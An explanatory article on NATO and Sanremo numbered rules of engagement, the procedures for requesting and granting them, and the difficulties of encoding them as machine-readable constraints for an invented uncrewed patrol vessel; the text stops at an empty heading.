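# NATO's numbered rules of engagement as machine-readable constraints

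## What rules of engagement are and how NATO grants them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a government or an alliance that set out when, where and how its armed forces may use force. They also cover actions short of force that an opponent might see as provocative, such as sailing close to a foreign warship. Governments issue them to settle the most politically sensitive decisions in advance, because one captain's decision can have political effects far beyond the ship. NATO keeps a standing catalogue of such rules, called a compendium. Each entry, called a measure, has a number and permits or prohibits one kind of action. The measures in force for one operation, with their blanks filled in, make up that operation's profile.

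NATO's definition of rules of engagement (ROE), as quoted in Lange (2015), *Rules of Engagement*, a set of training slides by a Belgian military legal adviser, covers force and also "actions which might be construed as provocative". A narrower definition in NATO and US use, which appears in the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, covers only starting or continuing combat with forces that a unit encounters. Lange lists whole groups of measures that involve no force. These govern where a force may position itself, how near it may come to others, and whether it may hold exercises in front of a potential enemy or simulate an attack. Under the wider definition, an uncrewed boat with no weapon aboard could therefore breach its ROE by going to the wrong place.

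A profile reflects law, policy and operational need. The law of armed conflict (the international law on the conduct of hostilities), other international law and each state's own law set the outer limit. Policy then forbids some of what the law allows. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a public catalogue written for any nation to use, gives the example of a government that tolerates less incidental harm to civilians than the law would. In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, gives the example of a ban on artillery fire that no forward observer directs. The law does not require an observer if the gunners take the proper precautions, but a government may require one for political reasons. Operational need favours broader permissions, since commanders ask for those without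 which they expect the mission to fail.

Cole and colleagues state that political direction gives no legal authority for force that the law forbids. Bumgardner, Cassatella and colleagues (2010) write in the *NATO Legal Deskbook*, a guide by NATO legal advisers that is not an official NATO statement, that obeying the ROE does not determine whether an act was lawful. They also advise drafters not to restate the law of armed conflict at length. National practice varies, and the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) allows commanders to issue ROE that reinforce particular legal rules, such as the protection of religious and cultural property. A profile that follows the Deskbook's advice leaves most of the law unstated, so a program that checked every measure in it perfectly would still check only part of what a soldier must obey.

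Operation orders, not ROE, assign missions and tasks. Lange's slides state that ROE are not missions, tasks or doctrine, and Bumgardner and colleagues would also keep tactics and weapon-safety steps out of them. For example, an order might send a frigate to stop ships that carry embargoed goods, while a measure permitting warning shots gives the captain one means of doing so. The frigate may complete the patrol without firing any. For an autonomous system, the goal must come from outside the profile, which can only restrict how the system pursues it.

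### MC 362 and what the public can know of it

NATO's compendium is part of MC 362. "MC" stands for the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. The committee sits below the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, in which the member states are represented. *Military Concept for NATO Peace Support Operations* (NATO, 1997) still listed MC 362 as under development in October 1997. Bumgardner and colleagues report that work on an update began in 1999 and ended in July 2003, and that the Council approved the result, MC 362/1, that year. *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement* (Lin, 2014), an article in a Taiwanese defence journal, gives two dates for the same edition, 27 June and 30 June 2003. By December 2022, the reference list in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) included MC 0362/2.

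That entry gives only a number and a title, so an outsider cannot tell from it what changed between the two editions. It is also unconfirmed whether MC 362/2 is still the current edition in 2026. All details below about the document's contents refer to the 2003 edition.

Bumgardner and colleagues call MC 362/1 "an unclassified document", but they warn that NATO reference documents may not always be available to readers outside the alliance. Both can be true because an unclassified NATO document is not necessarily public. NATO's security directive, for example, is marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED and carries a separate stamp for public disclosure. The directive defines NATO RESTRICTED as the lowest of four classifications, for information whose disclosure would be "detrimental to the interests or effectiveness of NATO". Access to MC 362 is limited, but the doctrine list does not show whether the current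 edition is marked NATO RESTRICTED. Profiles are treated differently, because ROE become classified once they are implemented in an operation plan, according to Bumgardner and colleagues.

Enough is public to show the structure of MC 362/1. Its five parts cover definitions and applicable law, self-defence, the principles governing the use of force, political direction, and the structure and procedures of the ROE. An annex lists the measures in numbered series, with each measure worded as a permission or a prohibition. Further annexes give guidance for air, land and maritime operations. Lin cites the text by page and gives the titles of seventeen series, from series 10 on the geographic position of a force to series 42 on attack, and describes the article's sources as official and open.

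Measure 132 in the compendium, as Bumgardner and colleagues reproduce it, authorises "DESIG force" to prevent the boarding, detention or seizure of "DESIG vessels, aircraft, vehicles or property". DESIG is short for "designated" and marks a parameter for the drafter to fill in. (The Sanremo Handbook uses SPECIFY instead, as Boddens Hosang notes.) Bumgardner and colleagues also print a completed version that could go into a profile, which authorises "minimum force" to protect NATO vessels, aircraft, vehicles or property.

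Public sources disagree on some of the numbers. Lange puts limits on specific weapons in series 35 and computer network attack in series 34, while Lin puts the limits on weapons in series 34. Lange's slides cover NATO, UN and EU rules under one heading and may mix them, or one of the two sources may contain an error. Anyone building software on a published version of the NATO numbering would want to see the original text first.

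### From request to implementation

Lange describes how NATO requests, authorises and implements a set of measures. The Council, through the Military Committee, sends planning guidelines to a strategic command, one of the alliance's top-level headquarters. The strategic command writes an operation plan and lists the measures it wants in Annex E. This request, called a ROEREQ, goes back through the Military Committee to the Council. The Council approves measures with a ROEAUTH, and the force commander puts them into effect with a ROEIMPL. Lange calls the request military and bottom-up, the authorisation political, and the implementation military and top-down. Bumgardner and colleagues add that operations staff do the drafting with help from lawyers, and that the Council considers the plan and the ROE as separate documents.

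The Sanremo Handbook prints a complete specimen set of such messages. In its invented scenario, Operation Restore Stability is enforcing UN sanctions against a state called ALPHA. The force already holds eight measures, including permission to fire warning shots and to order suspect ships to divert. Warships of a neighbouring state, BRAVO, are harassing the force, and BRAVO lets smugglers work in its territorial sea. The operation's commander therefore sends a ROEREQ for two more measures. Rule 20 D would permit force, up to deadly force, to counter force used to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F would permit entry into BRAVO's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling.

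The ROEREQ has five paragraphs: the justification, the new rules, the rules cancelled, the rules that stay in force, and remarks. The Handbook requires it to explain why the commander needs each rule and what will follow from a refusal. The specimen gives the reasons but is vague about the consequences. The superior, the Commander Multinational Force, answers with a ROEAUTH that grants 20 D but refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. The refusal is purely a policy decision, as the military situation had not changed. The operation's commander then sends the task force a ROEIMP with the full wording of 20 D and of every other rule still in force.

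In the specimen, one military commander answers another, and the political decision is not included. Bumgardner and colleagues write that only the Council level can change NATO's authorised ROE, so a request for any rule not already authorised has to go up to that level.

Each message repeats the complete list of rules in force, so a commander need keep only the latest one. Software can likewise load the whole profile from that message instead of rebuilding it from a chain of amendments. In the specimen ROEAUTH, however, the first paragraph lists rule 20C as newly authorised, although the request was for 20 D, which the second paragraph prints correctly. Rule 20 C was already in force. A staff officer who reads on will see the mistake, but a program that took its update from the first paragraph would grant 20 C again and leave out 20 D. The specimen ROEIMP is also mislabelled as a ROEAUTH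 in its subject line.

NATO's message types match the Handbook's in function, with small differences in name and in how they divide the work.

| Function | Cole and colleagues | Bumgardner and colleagues, for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for measures | ROEREQ | ROEREQ |
| Grant them | ROEAUTH | ROEAUTH |
| Refuse them | ROEAUTH | ROEDENY |
| Put them into effect | ROEIMP | ROEIMPL |
| Amplify a measure | a line marked AMPN inside the message | ROEAMPS |
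| Summarise what is approved | fourth paragraph of each message | ROESUMS |

The longer spelling, ROEIMPL, also appears in Army Study Guide's *Report and Message Formats*, a list of US Army messages, as the message for implementing or cancelling a specific rule. Bumgardner and colleagues mention that formatted messages are useful for requests, but neither they nor Lange reproduces a NATO layout. The match therefore holds for the kinds of message and the direction they travel, but whether NATO's messages have the same five paragraphs is unverified.

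### Retained measures and the narrowing principle

A unit may still need permission to use a measure that has been authorised. In the specimen profile, rule 24 B permits disabling fire, meaning shots intended to stop a ship, with a note that the operation's commander retains the rule, so a captain who meets a fleeing smuggler must ask before firing. The commander may release a retained measure for a single case, or for a set period, area or mission, by the quickest suitable means and with formal confirmation afterwards. NATO also has retained rules. Lange lists them along with a "release authority matrix", a table that belongs in the ROE annex.

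MC 362/1 also has dormant ROE, which the authorities have approved but which take effect only when a particular contingency occurs. A retained measure instead needs a decision by a named person, which sensor readings cannot replace. Dormant and retained measures look alike in a list of approved measures, so a programmer might mistakenly treat both as switched off.

Retention is one application of the general principle that a subordinate may narrow a measure but never widen it. Bumgardner and colleagues describe the ROE that the Council authorises as a ceiling, beneath which commanders may withhold measures or restrict them further. Cole and colleagues state the same principle for their own catalogue. British practice also follows it. The UK's Iraq Inquiry, in *Military planning for the invasion, January to March 2003*, quotes guidance that subordinate commanders must stay within the ROE they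 receive but "are not bound to use the full extent of the permissions granted".

Let L be the set of lawful actions, A the set of actions the Council has authorised, and C the set that a commander further down leaves open. The principle is that C must lie inside A, and A inside L. A computer can easily check the first condition where the parameters are numbers, provided it knows whether the measure permits or prohibits. A commander who changes "may fire within five miles" to "within two miles" narrows what the ship may do, but the same change to "must not approach within five miles" widens it.

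Member states narrow the profile as well. After the Council approves the ROE, each state makes them applicable to its own forces and may enter a caveat, which is a declared national exception. A caveat may be based on the state's own law, its reading of international law or of a UN mandate, or a policy such as refusing to use tear gas. National restrictions may not be more permissive than the authorised ROE. In the Sanremo Handbook's specimen table of four nations in one force, two have no permission for disabling fire, a third needs permission from higher authority, and the fourth has permission outright. One operation may therefore need a separate constraint set for each nation.

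NATO ROE do not limit the right of self-defence, which individuals and units exercise under their national law. That law differs from state to state, and some states let a commander restrict the right. Bumgardner and colleagues quote Admiral Woodward, who commanded British forces in the Falklands War, as saying he had in effect "taken away some of my commanders' right of self-defence" to keep the fighting from starting too soon. A human crew acts under its own national law, but for an uncrewed vessel someone would have to decide beforehand whose law applies, and whether a machine with nobody aboard counts as a self for the purposes of self-defence.

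### The logic of a measure

Turning a measure into something a program can apply takes a few ideas from logic. An obligation is an action that an agent must take. A prohibition is an obligation not to take an action, and an action is permitted when it is not prohibited. If O stands for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ stands for "not", a prohibition on action a is O(¬a) and a permission is ¬O(¬a). Permission to act leaves the agent free to refrain. For example, Rule 20 D lets a captain use force against interference but does not require it.

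Most measures are permissions or prohibitions, but obligations also appear alongside them. Bumgardner and colleagues mention duties to challenge or warn, to observe fire and to report certain incidents. Obligations need a different mechanism, because a filter that blocks forbidden actions can enforce a prohibition but cannot make a machine send a report.

The default determines whether an action is allowed when no measure addresses it. A restrictive default prohibits the action and a permissive one allows it, so the same list of measures can produce opposite behaviour. For example, if a profile does not mention jamming, a ship may jam under a permissive default but not under a restrictive one. The Sanremo Handbook uses a restrictive default, except for self-defence. Lin attributes the same default to MC 362/1, but this is weak evidence because Lin calls the document a "handbook" at that point,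 and the sentence follows the Sanremo wording so closely that it may well come from there. A restrictive default is therefore best treated as probable for NATO's own catalogue.

Explicit permissions can also overlap. Rule 20 C in the specimen profile already permits deadly force "to accomplish the mission", which arguably covers force against anyone who forcibly interferes with it. If so, 20 D adds nothing, and a program that compared the two sets of actions might discard it as redundant. The commander evidently wanted 20 D anyway, presumably because BRAVO was not the state under sanctions and a captain facing its warships should not have to infer the permission alone.

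Finally, each measure has conditions, and a program handles a condition as a predicate, a statement that it evaluates as true or false. For Rule 50 F, a program can check whether a vessel is inside BRAVO's territorial sea from its position and an agreed line on a chart. Whether it has entered "to disrupt smuggling" is harder to check because it depends on purpose. Rule 20 D depends on whether someone is using force and whether that force interferes with the mission. The filled-in measure 132 uses the term "minimum force", which Boddens Hosang understands as the least force suitable for resolving the situation, including deadly force if nothing less will do. Such terms are open-textured, meaning that someone has to judge afresh in each case whether they apply. People find them difficult too, and Cooper (2020), in *NATO Rules of Engagement*, finds that many concepts in NATO's ROE lack clarity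 and that the ambiguity may harm both the people involved and the mission.

It seems that a computer could handle the numbering, the blanks, the release authorities and the narrowing principle. It is unclear how many of the conditions in a real profile a program can evaluate from what it senses, and who is responsible for judging the rest when no commander is there to ask.

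## The Sanremo Handbook, 2009: a public catalogue of numbered rules

Whether a program can evaluate a rule's conditions depends on the rule's exact wording, and NATO has not published the full text of its measures. The Sanremo Handbook is public and prints its catalogue of rules in full. Its four authors are Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy, Major Phillip Drew of the Canadian Forces, Captain Rob McLaughlin of the Royal Australian Navy, and Dennis Mandsager, a retired US Navy captain at the US Naval War College. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, an independent training and research body in Sanremo, Italy, published the handbook in November 2009.

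Mandsager began the project because secrecy made ROE hard to teach. The War College's students come from many countries. Some arrived knowing little about ROE, while others knew a national or coalition set that they could not discuss with their classmates. Cole and colleagues spent three years on drafts, which they tested in two multinational workshops and two naval courses. Almost all their reviewers believed that the ROE for real operations must stay classified. One reason, which a Canadian military lawyer gave to a parliamentary committee in proceedings reproduced on openparliament.ca, is that opponents who read the rules would know what tactics to expect. A menu of possible rules reveals much less, because an opponent who knows that rule 23 C permits warning shots to enforce an instruction still does not know whether a particular ship has been given that rule.

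The Handbook is intended for real operations as well as training, but its best-documented uses are in training. The defence ministry of Hungary, a NATO member, arranged a translation, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *ROE Handbook* (2022), for courses on drafting and using ROE. A United Nations counter-piracy programme produced the Arabic version for the Institute. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* suggests the catalogue to military lawyers for exercises with allies, where they can go through it rule by rule and tabulate what each nation's forces may do.

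### How far it can stand in for NATO's catalogue

Three of the four authors came from NATO members, and the two catalogues share the same basic structure and request procedure.

The Sanremo Handbook's numbers do not match NATO's, however. In Lin's account of MC 362/1, series 10 covers the geographic position of a force and series 42 covers attack. In the Sanremo Handbook, series 10 covers individual self-defence and series 42 covers the inspection, seizure and destruction of property. Measure 132 in NATO's *Legal Deskbook*, on preventing the boarding or seizure of vessels, is closest to Sanremo's rules 22 B and 22 C, while Sanremo's series 132 covers psychological operations.

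NATO's ROE do not limit self-defence, whereas Sanremo's series 10 and 11 let a government limit it if its national law allows. The Sanremo Handbook also never mentions MC 362. Its catalogue can therefore show how a system of numbered rules works and where one would be hard to apply in a program, but not what NATO permits.

In 2022 the Naval War College's journal, *International Law Studies*, published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a guide to drafting national and multinational ROE. Its abstract lists the same uses as the Sanremo text (training, exercises, war games and operations) and does not describe any change to the numbering, the default or the wording of the rules. An encoded profile should record which handbook its numbers come from, since a later edition may reuse a number for a different rule. The rule numbers below are from the 2009 handbook.

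### How the catalogue is built

The catalogue sorts its rules into 14 groups and 55 series. A group covers a broad area of military activity, a series covers one activity within it, and each lettered rule is one option for that activity. For example, rule 23 C belongs to series 23, on warning shots, in the group on mission accomplishment. Many numbers are spare, for drafters to use when no printed rule fits. They include series 28 and 29, the letters from 23 E to 23 Z, and everything from 150 upwards.

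Because of the spare numbers, a rule number does not always identify a rule. The specimen request, for example, includes a rule 50 F on entering BRAVO's territorial sea, but the printed options in series 50 stop at 50 E. The imaginary staff wrote 50 F for this one operation, although 50 D already permits entry into a specified area for a specified purpose. Another staff could give the same number to a different rule. A program would not find 50 F in the compendium, so it has to work from the full text in the message.

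Cole and colleagues give ranges, weapon types, nationalities and kinds of conduct as examples of what can fill a SPECIFY blank. Some are much easier for a program to handle than others. A range is a number with a unit, and a nationality is an item on a list. But rule 25 B permits the search of "(SPECIFY persons) in (SPECIFY circumstances)", and a drafter could write almost anything in the second blank, including "when they behave suspiciously". Filling in a blank can therefore add an open-textured term to a rule that had none.

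The blanks are also marked inconsistently. Rule 100 D misspells the marker as SPECFY, rule 141 B has one marker in lower case, and rule 91 C leaves a range as "xxx". Software that searched only for "SPECIFY" in capitals would miss these blanks and might put an unfinished rule into force.

Notes in the compendium explain how to use a series or a rule, whereas the AMPN lines in messages normally add instructions for one operation. Some notes also contain real limits, which a programmer could miss by treating the notes as comments. The note to series 30 prohibits attacks on medical personnel, chaplains and people who are out of the fight. Under series 63, crews must take care not to blind the people steering a ship or flying an aircraft. A note to rule 94 C calls for every effort to get a coastal state's consent before chasing pirates into its waters. The specimen messages copy the rules without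 the notes, so a program that received only the messages would lack these limits.

### Warning shots, identification and distance

Three series show the range of things a rule can regulate.

| Rule | Effect | Blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 23 A | Prohibits warning shots | None |
| 23 B | Permits them near certain elements | Elements |
| 23 C | Permits them to compel compliance | Instructions |
| 23 D | Permits them | None |
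| 31 A | Requires visual identification of a target | None |
| 31 B | Requires visual identification and other means | Number or combination of means |
| 31 C | Requires a chosen mix of means | Number or combination of means |
| 31 D | Prohibits using information from a source | Source |
| 31 E | Permits using one kind of information from a source | Kind, source |
| 31 F | Permits using information from a source | Source |
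| 53 A | Prohibits approaching closer than a set distance | Distance, forces |
| 53 B | Permits approaching within a distance for a purpose | Distance, forces, purpose |
| 53 C | Permits approaching within a distance | Distance, forces |
| 53 D | Permits unrestricted approach | Forces |

Series 23 applies only outside self-defence. Rule 23 B limits where shots may go, and 23 C limits what they are for. Cole and colleagues allow a drafter to choose two rules from one series but do not explain how to combine them. If a profile contains both 23 B and 23 C, treating them as separate permissions would allow any shot that is near the named vessels or enforces the named instructions (B ∪ C, where B and C are the sets of shots each rule permits). A cautious drafter may have meant to allow only shots that meet both conditions (B ∩ C). The safest course is to write both conditions into a single rule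 under a spare letter.

Series 31 sets a standard of evidence. Rule 31 C lists thirteen means of identification, among them sight, thermal imaging, the sound a vessel makes, the track it has followed, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly craft answer a coded radio query. The drafter decides how many are necessary or which combination. A program can handle this easily. Let xᵢ be 1 if the i-th means has identified the target and 0 if it has not. A profile that demands any two means then requires

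x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₃ ≥ 2.

The rule sets no confidence threshold that each means of identification must meet before it counts as 1. It also counts two sensors as two pieces of evidence even if the same fog has caused errors in both. The lettering can also cause errors, since IFF is item a in rule 31 B and item b in rule 31 C.

Rule 31 A looks simpler but raises a harder problem for an uncrewed boat. It allows only visual identification, which a note extends to magnifiers such as binoculars, telescopes and periscopes. Rules 31 B and 31 C list electro-optical and thermal sensors separately from visual means. On a literal reading, a camera would not satisfy 31 A, and an uncrewed boat could never identify a target under it. One could argue that the camera serves the same purpose as a periscope for a person watching the video on shore. The Handbook does not settle this, so whoever grants the rule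 would have to decide whether a camera counts as visual means.

The word "within" is ambiguous in series 53. Suppose rule 53 C permits a ship to approach BRAVO's warships within two miles. A ship 200 metres away is within two miles, so on a literal reading the rule allows any approach, exactly as 53 D does. The rule presumably means that the ship may come as close as two miles but no closer, since otherwise 53 D would be unnecessary. Until someone settles the meaning, a program cannot tell whether a subordinate who changes two miles to one has narrowed the permission or widened it.

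### The compulsory series

Every profile must contain a rule from each of series 10 (individual self-defence), 11 (unit self-defence), 12 (protection of others), 60 (warnings) and 70 (carrying weapons). A profile for a mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule from series 20, on force to accomplish the mission. In an armed conflict, the profile needs rules from series 30 (attacks on military objectives) and 32 (neutrals). Series 31 is optional even then, although according to a note, drafters should consider it together with series 30.

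Drafters can meet the requirement with either a prohibition or a permission. A relief mission in a country that has not agreed to foreign weapons could include rule 70 A, which forbids members of the force to carry them. The default would forbid this anyway, but the compulsory series require the drafters to decide the point and tell everyone what they decided.

The other series are optional, and Cole and colleagues suggest which to consider for each environment and task. They list sixteen series for operations at sea and two for outer space. The drafter then looks through the rest of the compendium, writes any new rules, decides which to keep, and compares the result with the mission's tasks before seeking approval.

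Software could easily check that the compulsory series are present, once someone has specified whether there is an armed conflict. This check would reject the Handbook's own specimen profile for Operation Restore Stability, which has rules from series 10, 11, 12 and 20 but none from 60 or 70. A person would probably assume that a boarding party may carry weapons, since the profile permits deadly force. A program that applied the default literally would allow the ship to fire warning shots but would not allow the boarding party to carry weapons.

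### The default and its exceptions

The Handbook's restrictive default bars any action that the ROE do not address, with three main exceptions:

- Individuals and units may defend themselves unless a rule in the self-defence group limits that right.
- Ships and aircraft may exercise their navigation and overflight rights under international law. These include innocent passage, meaning passage through another state's territorial sea that does not threaten it.
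- Forces may use direct fire and observed indirect fire. In direct fire the person aiming can see the target. In observed indirect fire that person cannot, but an observer sees where the rounds land. Unobserved indirect fire needs a rule.

The exception for direct and observed fire covers only the method of fire. A gun crew still needs separate authority to use force, such as self-defence or a rule from series 20.

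Let E(a) mean that an exception covers action a, P(a) that a rule permits it, and F(a) that a rule forbids it. A first attempt at the Handbook's scheme, for lawful actions, is

allowed(a) = (E(a) ∨ P(a)) ∧ ¬F(a).

In words, an action is allowed if an exception or a permission covers it and no rule forbids it.

This formula gives the wrong result for rule 10 B, which permits non-deadly force in individual self-defence. Self-defence is an exception, so deadly force is already allowed, and the formula would leave it available because 10 B does not forbid it. But a drafter who chooses 10 B over 10 C, which permits force "up to and including deadly force", almost certainly means to withhold deadly force. A programmer would have to encode 10 B as a prohibition even though it is worded as a permission.

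Series 60 has a similar problem. Rule 60 A prohibits warnings, but the note at the head of the series states that nothing in it prohibits anyone from communicating or displaying a warning signal. The note may be meant to protect routine safety signals, but a program cannot apply both the rule and the note as written.

Because of the exception for navigation, a missing rule can have different effects in different places. If a profile has no rule from series 53, a ship on the high seas is probably still allowed to sail close to a foreign warship, because it is using its freedom of navigation. Soldiers on land have no equivalent right to approach a foreign army's position. To interpret the missing rule, the software would need data on where the unit is and what the law of the sea allows there.

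The default can also produce odd results when a profile omits a rule. A note to series 93 requires separate rules for compliant boardings, where the master and crew cooperate, and non-compliant ones, where nobody has obtained agreement to board. The specimen profile contains only rule 93 G, for non-compliant boarding. Read literally, the profile would let the force board a suspect ship without agreement, once the higher commander had released the rule, but not a ship whose master had invited the boarding party aboard. No sensible captain would read it that way, but a program would unless someone added the principle that authority for the harder boarding includes authority for the easier one.

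### The default in US standing rules

According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, the US Standing Rules of Engagement, dating from 2005, by contrast generally let commanders use any available weapon or tactic and reasonable force to accomplish the mission. Subordinate commanders may issue supplemental measures only to restrict this freedom, so a weapon or tactic stays available until one of those measures limits it. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commanders, who head the major US commands, hold a separate set of supplemental measures, which generally permit operations, tactics or weapons that are otherwise off limits.

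Under the US default, whether a ship may use a measure therefore depends on whether senior authorities have reserved it. Suppose a US ship and a ship under the Sanremo scheme are both on lawful missions with only their standing rules. Both may defend themselves and navigate freely, but only the US ship may also use reasonable force to carry out its mission, except for those reserved measures.

A US unit that uses the Sanremo catalogue in an exercise has to switch defaults. People can learn this in a briefing, but software needs the default as a separate setting included with the profile. The US version also needs a list of the reserved actions. Much of the US document is classified SECRET, so a public version of that list would be incomplete.

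### Why the options contradict one another

The preface describes the catalogue's options as "multiple, and often inconsistent". They are deliberately so, because states have signed different treaties and disagree about international law, policy and how much authority commanders should have. Series 80, for example, includes both a ban on all land mines (rule 80 A) and permission to use them, including anti-personnel mines (rule 80 I). Cole and colleagues did not try to get governments to agree on each rule. They thought it more important that each nation tell the force commander which rules it had chosen.

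Loading the whole compendium into a program as a set of constraints would therefore produce dozens of contradictions. Only a finished profile can be consistent, and even there a simple test for contradictions is too strict. A profile might use 53 A to prohibit approaching BRAVO's warships closer than five miles, and 53 B to permit an approach to one mile to identify them. The rules overlap, but an officer would read them as a general prohibition with an exception. The formula above would block the approach for identification, because under it a prohibition always overrides a permission. Giving priority to the more specific rule would fix this case, but the Handbook contains no such principle, and it is not always obvious which rule is more specific.

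Differences between nations are harder still. Cole and colleagues advise governments to negotiate over them and warn against settling for the "lowest common denominator". Under their specimen table of four nations, for example, a mixed group of uncrewed boats limited to what all four allow could defend other nations' units but do nothing else in the table, and one nation would need permission from higher authority even for that. Only one of the four allows its ships to carry out boardings. A commander would do better to give each task to a boat whose nation permits it.

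The same table contains a numbering error. It lists warning shots as 23A, with YES for three nations, but rule 23 A in the compendium prohibits warning shots. The label makes the meaning clear to a reader, but a program that matched the table to the compendium by number would record a prohibition for the three nations that have permission.

### Rule 590: an older British design

Britain used numbered ROE with lettered options long before the Handbook. One example is Rule 590, from Hong Kong, then a British territory, where the Royal Navy had Peacock-class patrol vessels. The rule is in *Armed incursions by China and Royal Navy rules of engagement* (1990), a file of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO), Britain's foreign ministry. The sheet is undated, but its options match the ones officials discussed in May 1990. It bears the reference "NATO 119(2)" and the marking UK EYES B, a British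 restriction on who may read it. The reference alone does not prove that NATO used the rule, and MC 362 was still under development seven years later, so Rule 590 is evidence only of British practice.

The rule covers the open preparation and firing of weapons near forces that are or may be hostile. Option A prohibits a designated activity in their presence. Option B permits it, but not towards them, and option C permits it towards them as well. Options D and E cover training and exercises, including activity "under the pretext of training". Option F permits warning fire ahead or astern of designated units, and option G permits firing weapons or dropping ordnance without further conditions.

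The activity comes from a numbered list: maintaining radar contact (1), moving armament (2), switching on fire-control radar (3), displaying small arms (4), firing weapons (5), dropping ordnance (6) and other (7). According to a note, staff should signal the activity by its number. Options A to E each take an activity, so five letters and six named activities give thirty settings that a short message can convey. Item 7 allows free text, but a program could read all the others from a fixed table.

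The 1990 papers show the system in use. Chinese vessels had been entering Hong Kong waters more often, and in one incident men in Chinese uniform had brandished weapons at a police launch. Paul (1990), in *Hong Kong*, a minute from the FCO's Hong Kong Department, reported that the FCO and the Ministry of Defence thought the local commander's proposals carried an unnecessary risk of unintended escalation. Four days later Hatfield (1990), in *Hong Kong Patrol Craft*, asked a defence minister to approve four more modest changes. The existing profile had option C of Rule 590 for radar contact only. FCO's *Proposed Changes to Hong Kong ROE (Peacock Class Vessels)* (1990) lists the addition, option B for the display of small arms. Crews could then show their rifles as a deterrent but not point them at anyone. Hatfield feared that pointing them might start a shooting incident.

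A program would have to store a letter for each activity in this profile, because radar is at C and small arms are at B. The officials similarly assigned separate letters under Rule 510, on loading weapons, where they proposed option D for pistols and rifles and kept the stricter option C for machine guns.

A draft telegram in the file objects that some of the commander's proposals would go "slightly too far up the scale", which implies that the options run from mildest to strongest. Rule 590's options roughly follow that order, although exercises in a notified area (option D) are arguably milder than aiming at a potential enemy (option C). The Sanremo letters don't follow such an order, so software cannot tell which of two rules is more permissive by comparing their letters. For example, rule 25 F permits deadly force to disarm people, while 25 G prohibits detaining them.

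The Sanremo Handbook spreads the subject of Rule 590 over several series. Exercises and the aiming of weapons are in series 54, fire-control radar is in 63, and warning shots are in 23. The handbook has free-text blanks in place of most of the codes. This gives drafters flexibility, but the British version would be easier for a program to read.

Even the British profile may not have contained everything a captain needed. Hatfield mentions in brackets that the Governor and the commander of British forces had agreed to apply the ROE only up to one mile inside the territorial boundary, to avoid disputes over jurisdiction. If that agreement was not in the numbered profile, a patrol boat programmed from the profile alone would have applied the rules all the way to the boundary.

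## Translating a profile into code: an uncrewed patrol vessel

An invented example shows which parts of a profile are easy to translate into code and which are not. In peacetime, a navy charters a supply ship with a civilian crew and sends an uncrewed vessel to guard it in international waters. The guard vessel carries a machine gun, a radio, a loudspeaker, radar, and a camera that can identify another craft within 400 metres. It can also push small boats aside with its padded bow. An operator ashore watches its sensors, and the vessel can use one of its rules only after a Force Commander at a distant headquarters releases that rule.

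Armed forces are interested in this kind of task. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025), a study of uncrewed vessels in disputes short of war, cites a 2025 article about military researchers who asked industry for uncrewed systems to protect cargo ships.

The guard vessel's profile has ten rules from the Sanremo Handbook, including one from every series the Handbook requires for a peacetime mission. The profile therefore passes the completeness check, which the Handbook's own example fails.

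### The ten rules as data

To make the rules usable by a program, a programmer rewrites each sentence as a record with fixed fields. The fields are the action, the actor who takes it, the object it affects, the condition under which the rule applies, any parameter, the authority needed to use the rule, and whether the rule permits, prohibits or requires the action. Each field accepts only a certain type of value. The distance in rule 53 A, for example, must be a number of metres, so the software would reject the profile if a drafter had left SPECIFY in the blank.

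In the table, "standing" means that the rule needs no further release.

| Rule | Effect | Action | Actor | Object | Condition | Parameter | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 C | Permits | Force, up to deadly force | An individual | Attacker | Actual or imminent attack on that individual | None | Standing |
| 11 C | Permits | Force, up to deadly force | Unit commander | Attacker | Actual or imminent attack on a named group | The Force; the supply ship's civilian crew | Standing |
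| 12 A | Prohibits | Any force | Guard vessel | Anyone | Purpose is to protect people outside the Force | None | Standing |
| 20 A | Permits | Non-deadly force | Guard vessel | Anyone | Purpose is to accomplish the mission | None | Standing |
| 23 C | Permits | Warning shots | Guard vessel | A craft under instruction | The craft has not complied | Instruction to stay 500 m from the guard vessel | Force Commander's release |
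| 24 A | Prohibits | Disabling fire | Guard vessel | Any craft | None | None | Standing |
| 31 A | Requires | Visual identification | Guard vessel | Target | Before using force against it | None | Standing |
| 53 A | Prohibits | Approaching | Guard vessel | Craft not yet visually identified | Range is below the set distance | 500 m | Standing |
| 60 B | Permits | Warnings | Guard vessel | Anyone | None | None | Standing |
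| 70 F | Permits | Carrying weapons | Members of the Force | None | None | None | Standing |

The programmer has to supply most of the actor column, because the Handbook's sentences rarely name an actor. Rule 70 F, an exception, permits "members of the Force" to carry weapons, but no member of the Force carries a gun bolted to an uncrewed hull. If the rule doesn't cover the gun, the restrictive default applies and the guard vessel should have sailed unarmed. A one-sentence AMPN line under 70 F could settle this.

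Three of the ten rules have no condition to evaluate (24 A, 60 B and 70 F). Three more depend on ranges or on whether the camera has identified a craft, which the vessel can determine (23 C, 31 A and 53 A). Rules 12 A and 20 A depend on the purpose of the vessel's action. Software can record the goal behind each action it plans, but one action can serve two goals. For example, pushing a boat away from the supply ship both accomplishes the mission and protects the crew. Rules 10 C and 11 C, the only ones that permit deadly force, depend on whether an attack is under way or imminent, which no sensor can detect directly.

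### What a consistency checker finds

A consistency checker is a program that searches for a situation in which one rule permits an action and another prohibits it. Let Pᵢ(a, s) mean that rule i permits action a in situation s, and let Fⱼ(a, s) mean that rule j prohibits it. The two rules conflict if

∃a, s: Pᵢ(a, s) ∧ Fⱼ(a, s),

that is, if at least one action in at least one situation falls under both.

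For this purpose, rule 31 A works as a ban on force against any target the vessel has not identified visually. The profile then has six permissions and four prohibitions, which gives 24 pairs to compare. Eight of them overlap if warning shots do not count as force. Rules 10 C, 11 C and 20 A each overlap with both 24 A and 31 A, and rules 11 C and 20 A also overlap with 12 A.

#### The civilian crew

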